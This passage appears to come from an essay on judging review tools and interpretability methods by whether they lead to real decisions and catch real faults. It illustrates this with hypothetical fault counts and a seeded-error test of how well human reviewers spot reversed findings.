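Suppose that in every 100 reviews, a tool exposes two faults that people would otherwise have missed, but leads them to skip checks that would have caught three others. A company that uses the tool in 100 reviews one year releases one more fault than it would have without it. If it uses the tool in 900 reviews the next year, it releases nine more. A manager who looked only at how many teams had adopted the tool would consider the second year a success.

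*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes a better standard: whether interpretability enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This standard would rule out a chart that people like but don't act on, although a reassuring chart could still pass. DeltaTribe's list of familiar inputs, for example, led to a concrete decision to start a pilot.

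A company therefore also has to find out whether its tools and checks catch real faults. The medical software company could secretly reverse findings in 20 notes and mix them in with the others. If reviewers noticed 16 of the 20, that would suggest they catch about 80% of reversals. A version with a true reversal rate of 1 in 400, worse than the company intended to allow, would then have a 5% chance of passing. The company could restore the original protection by increasing the test from 2,400 notes to 3,000, or by improving how reviewers compare the notes with the recordings.
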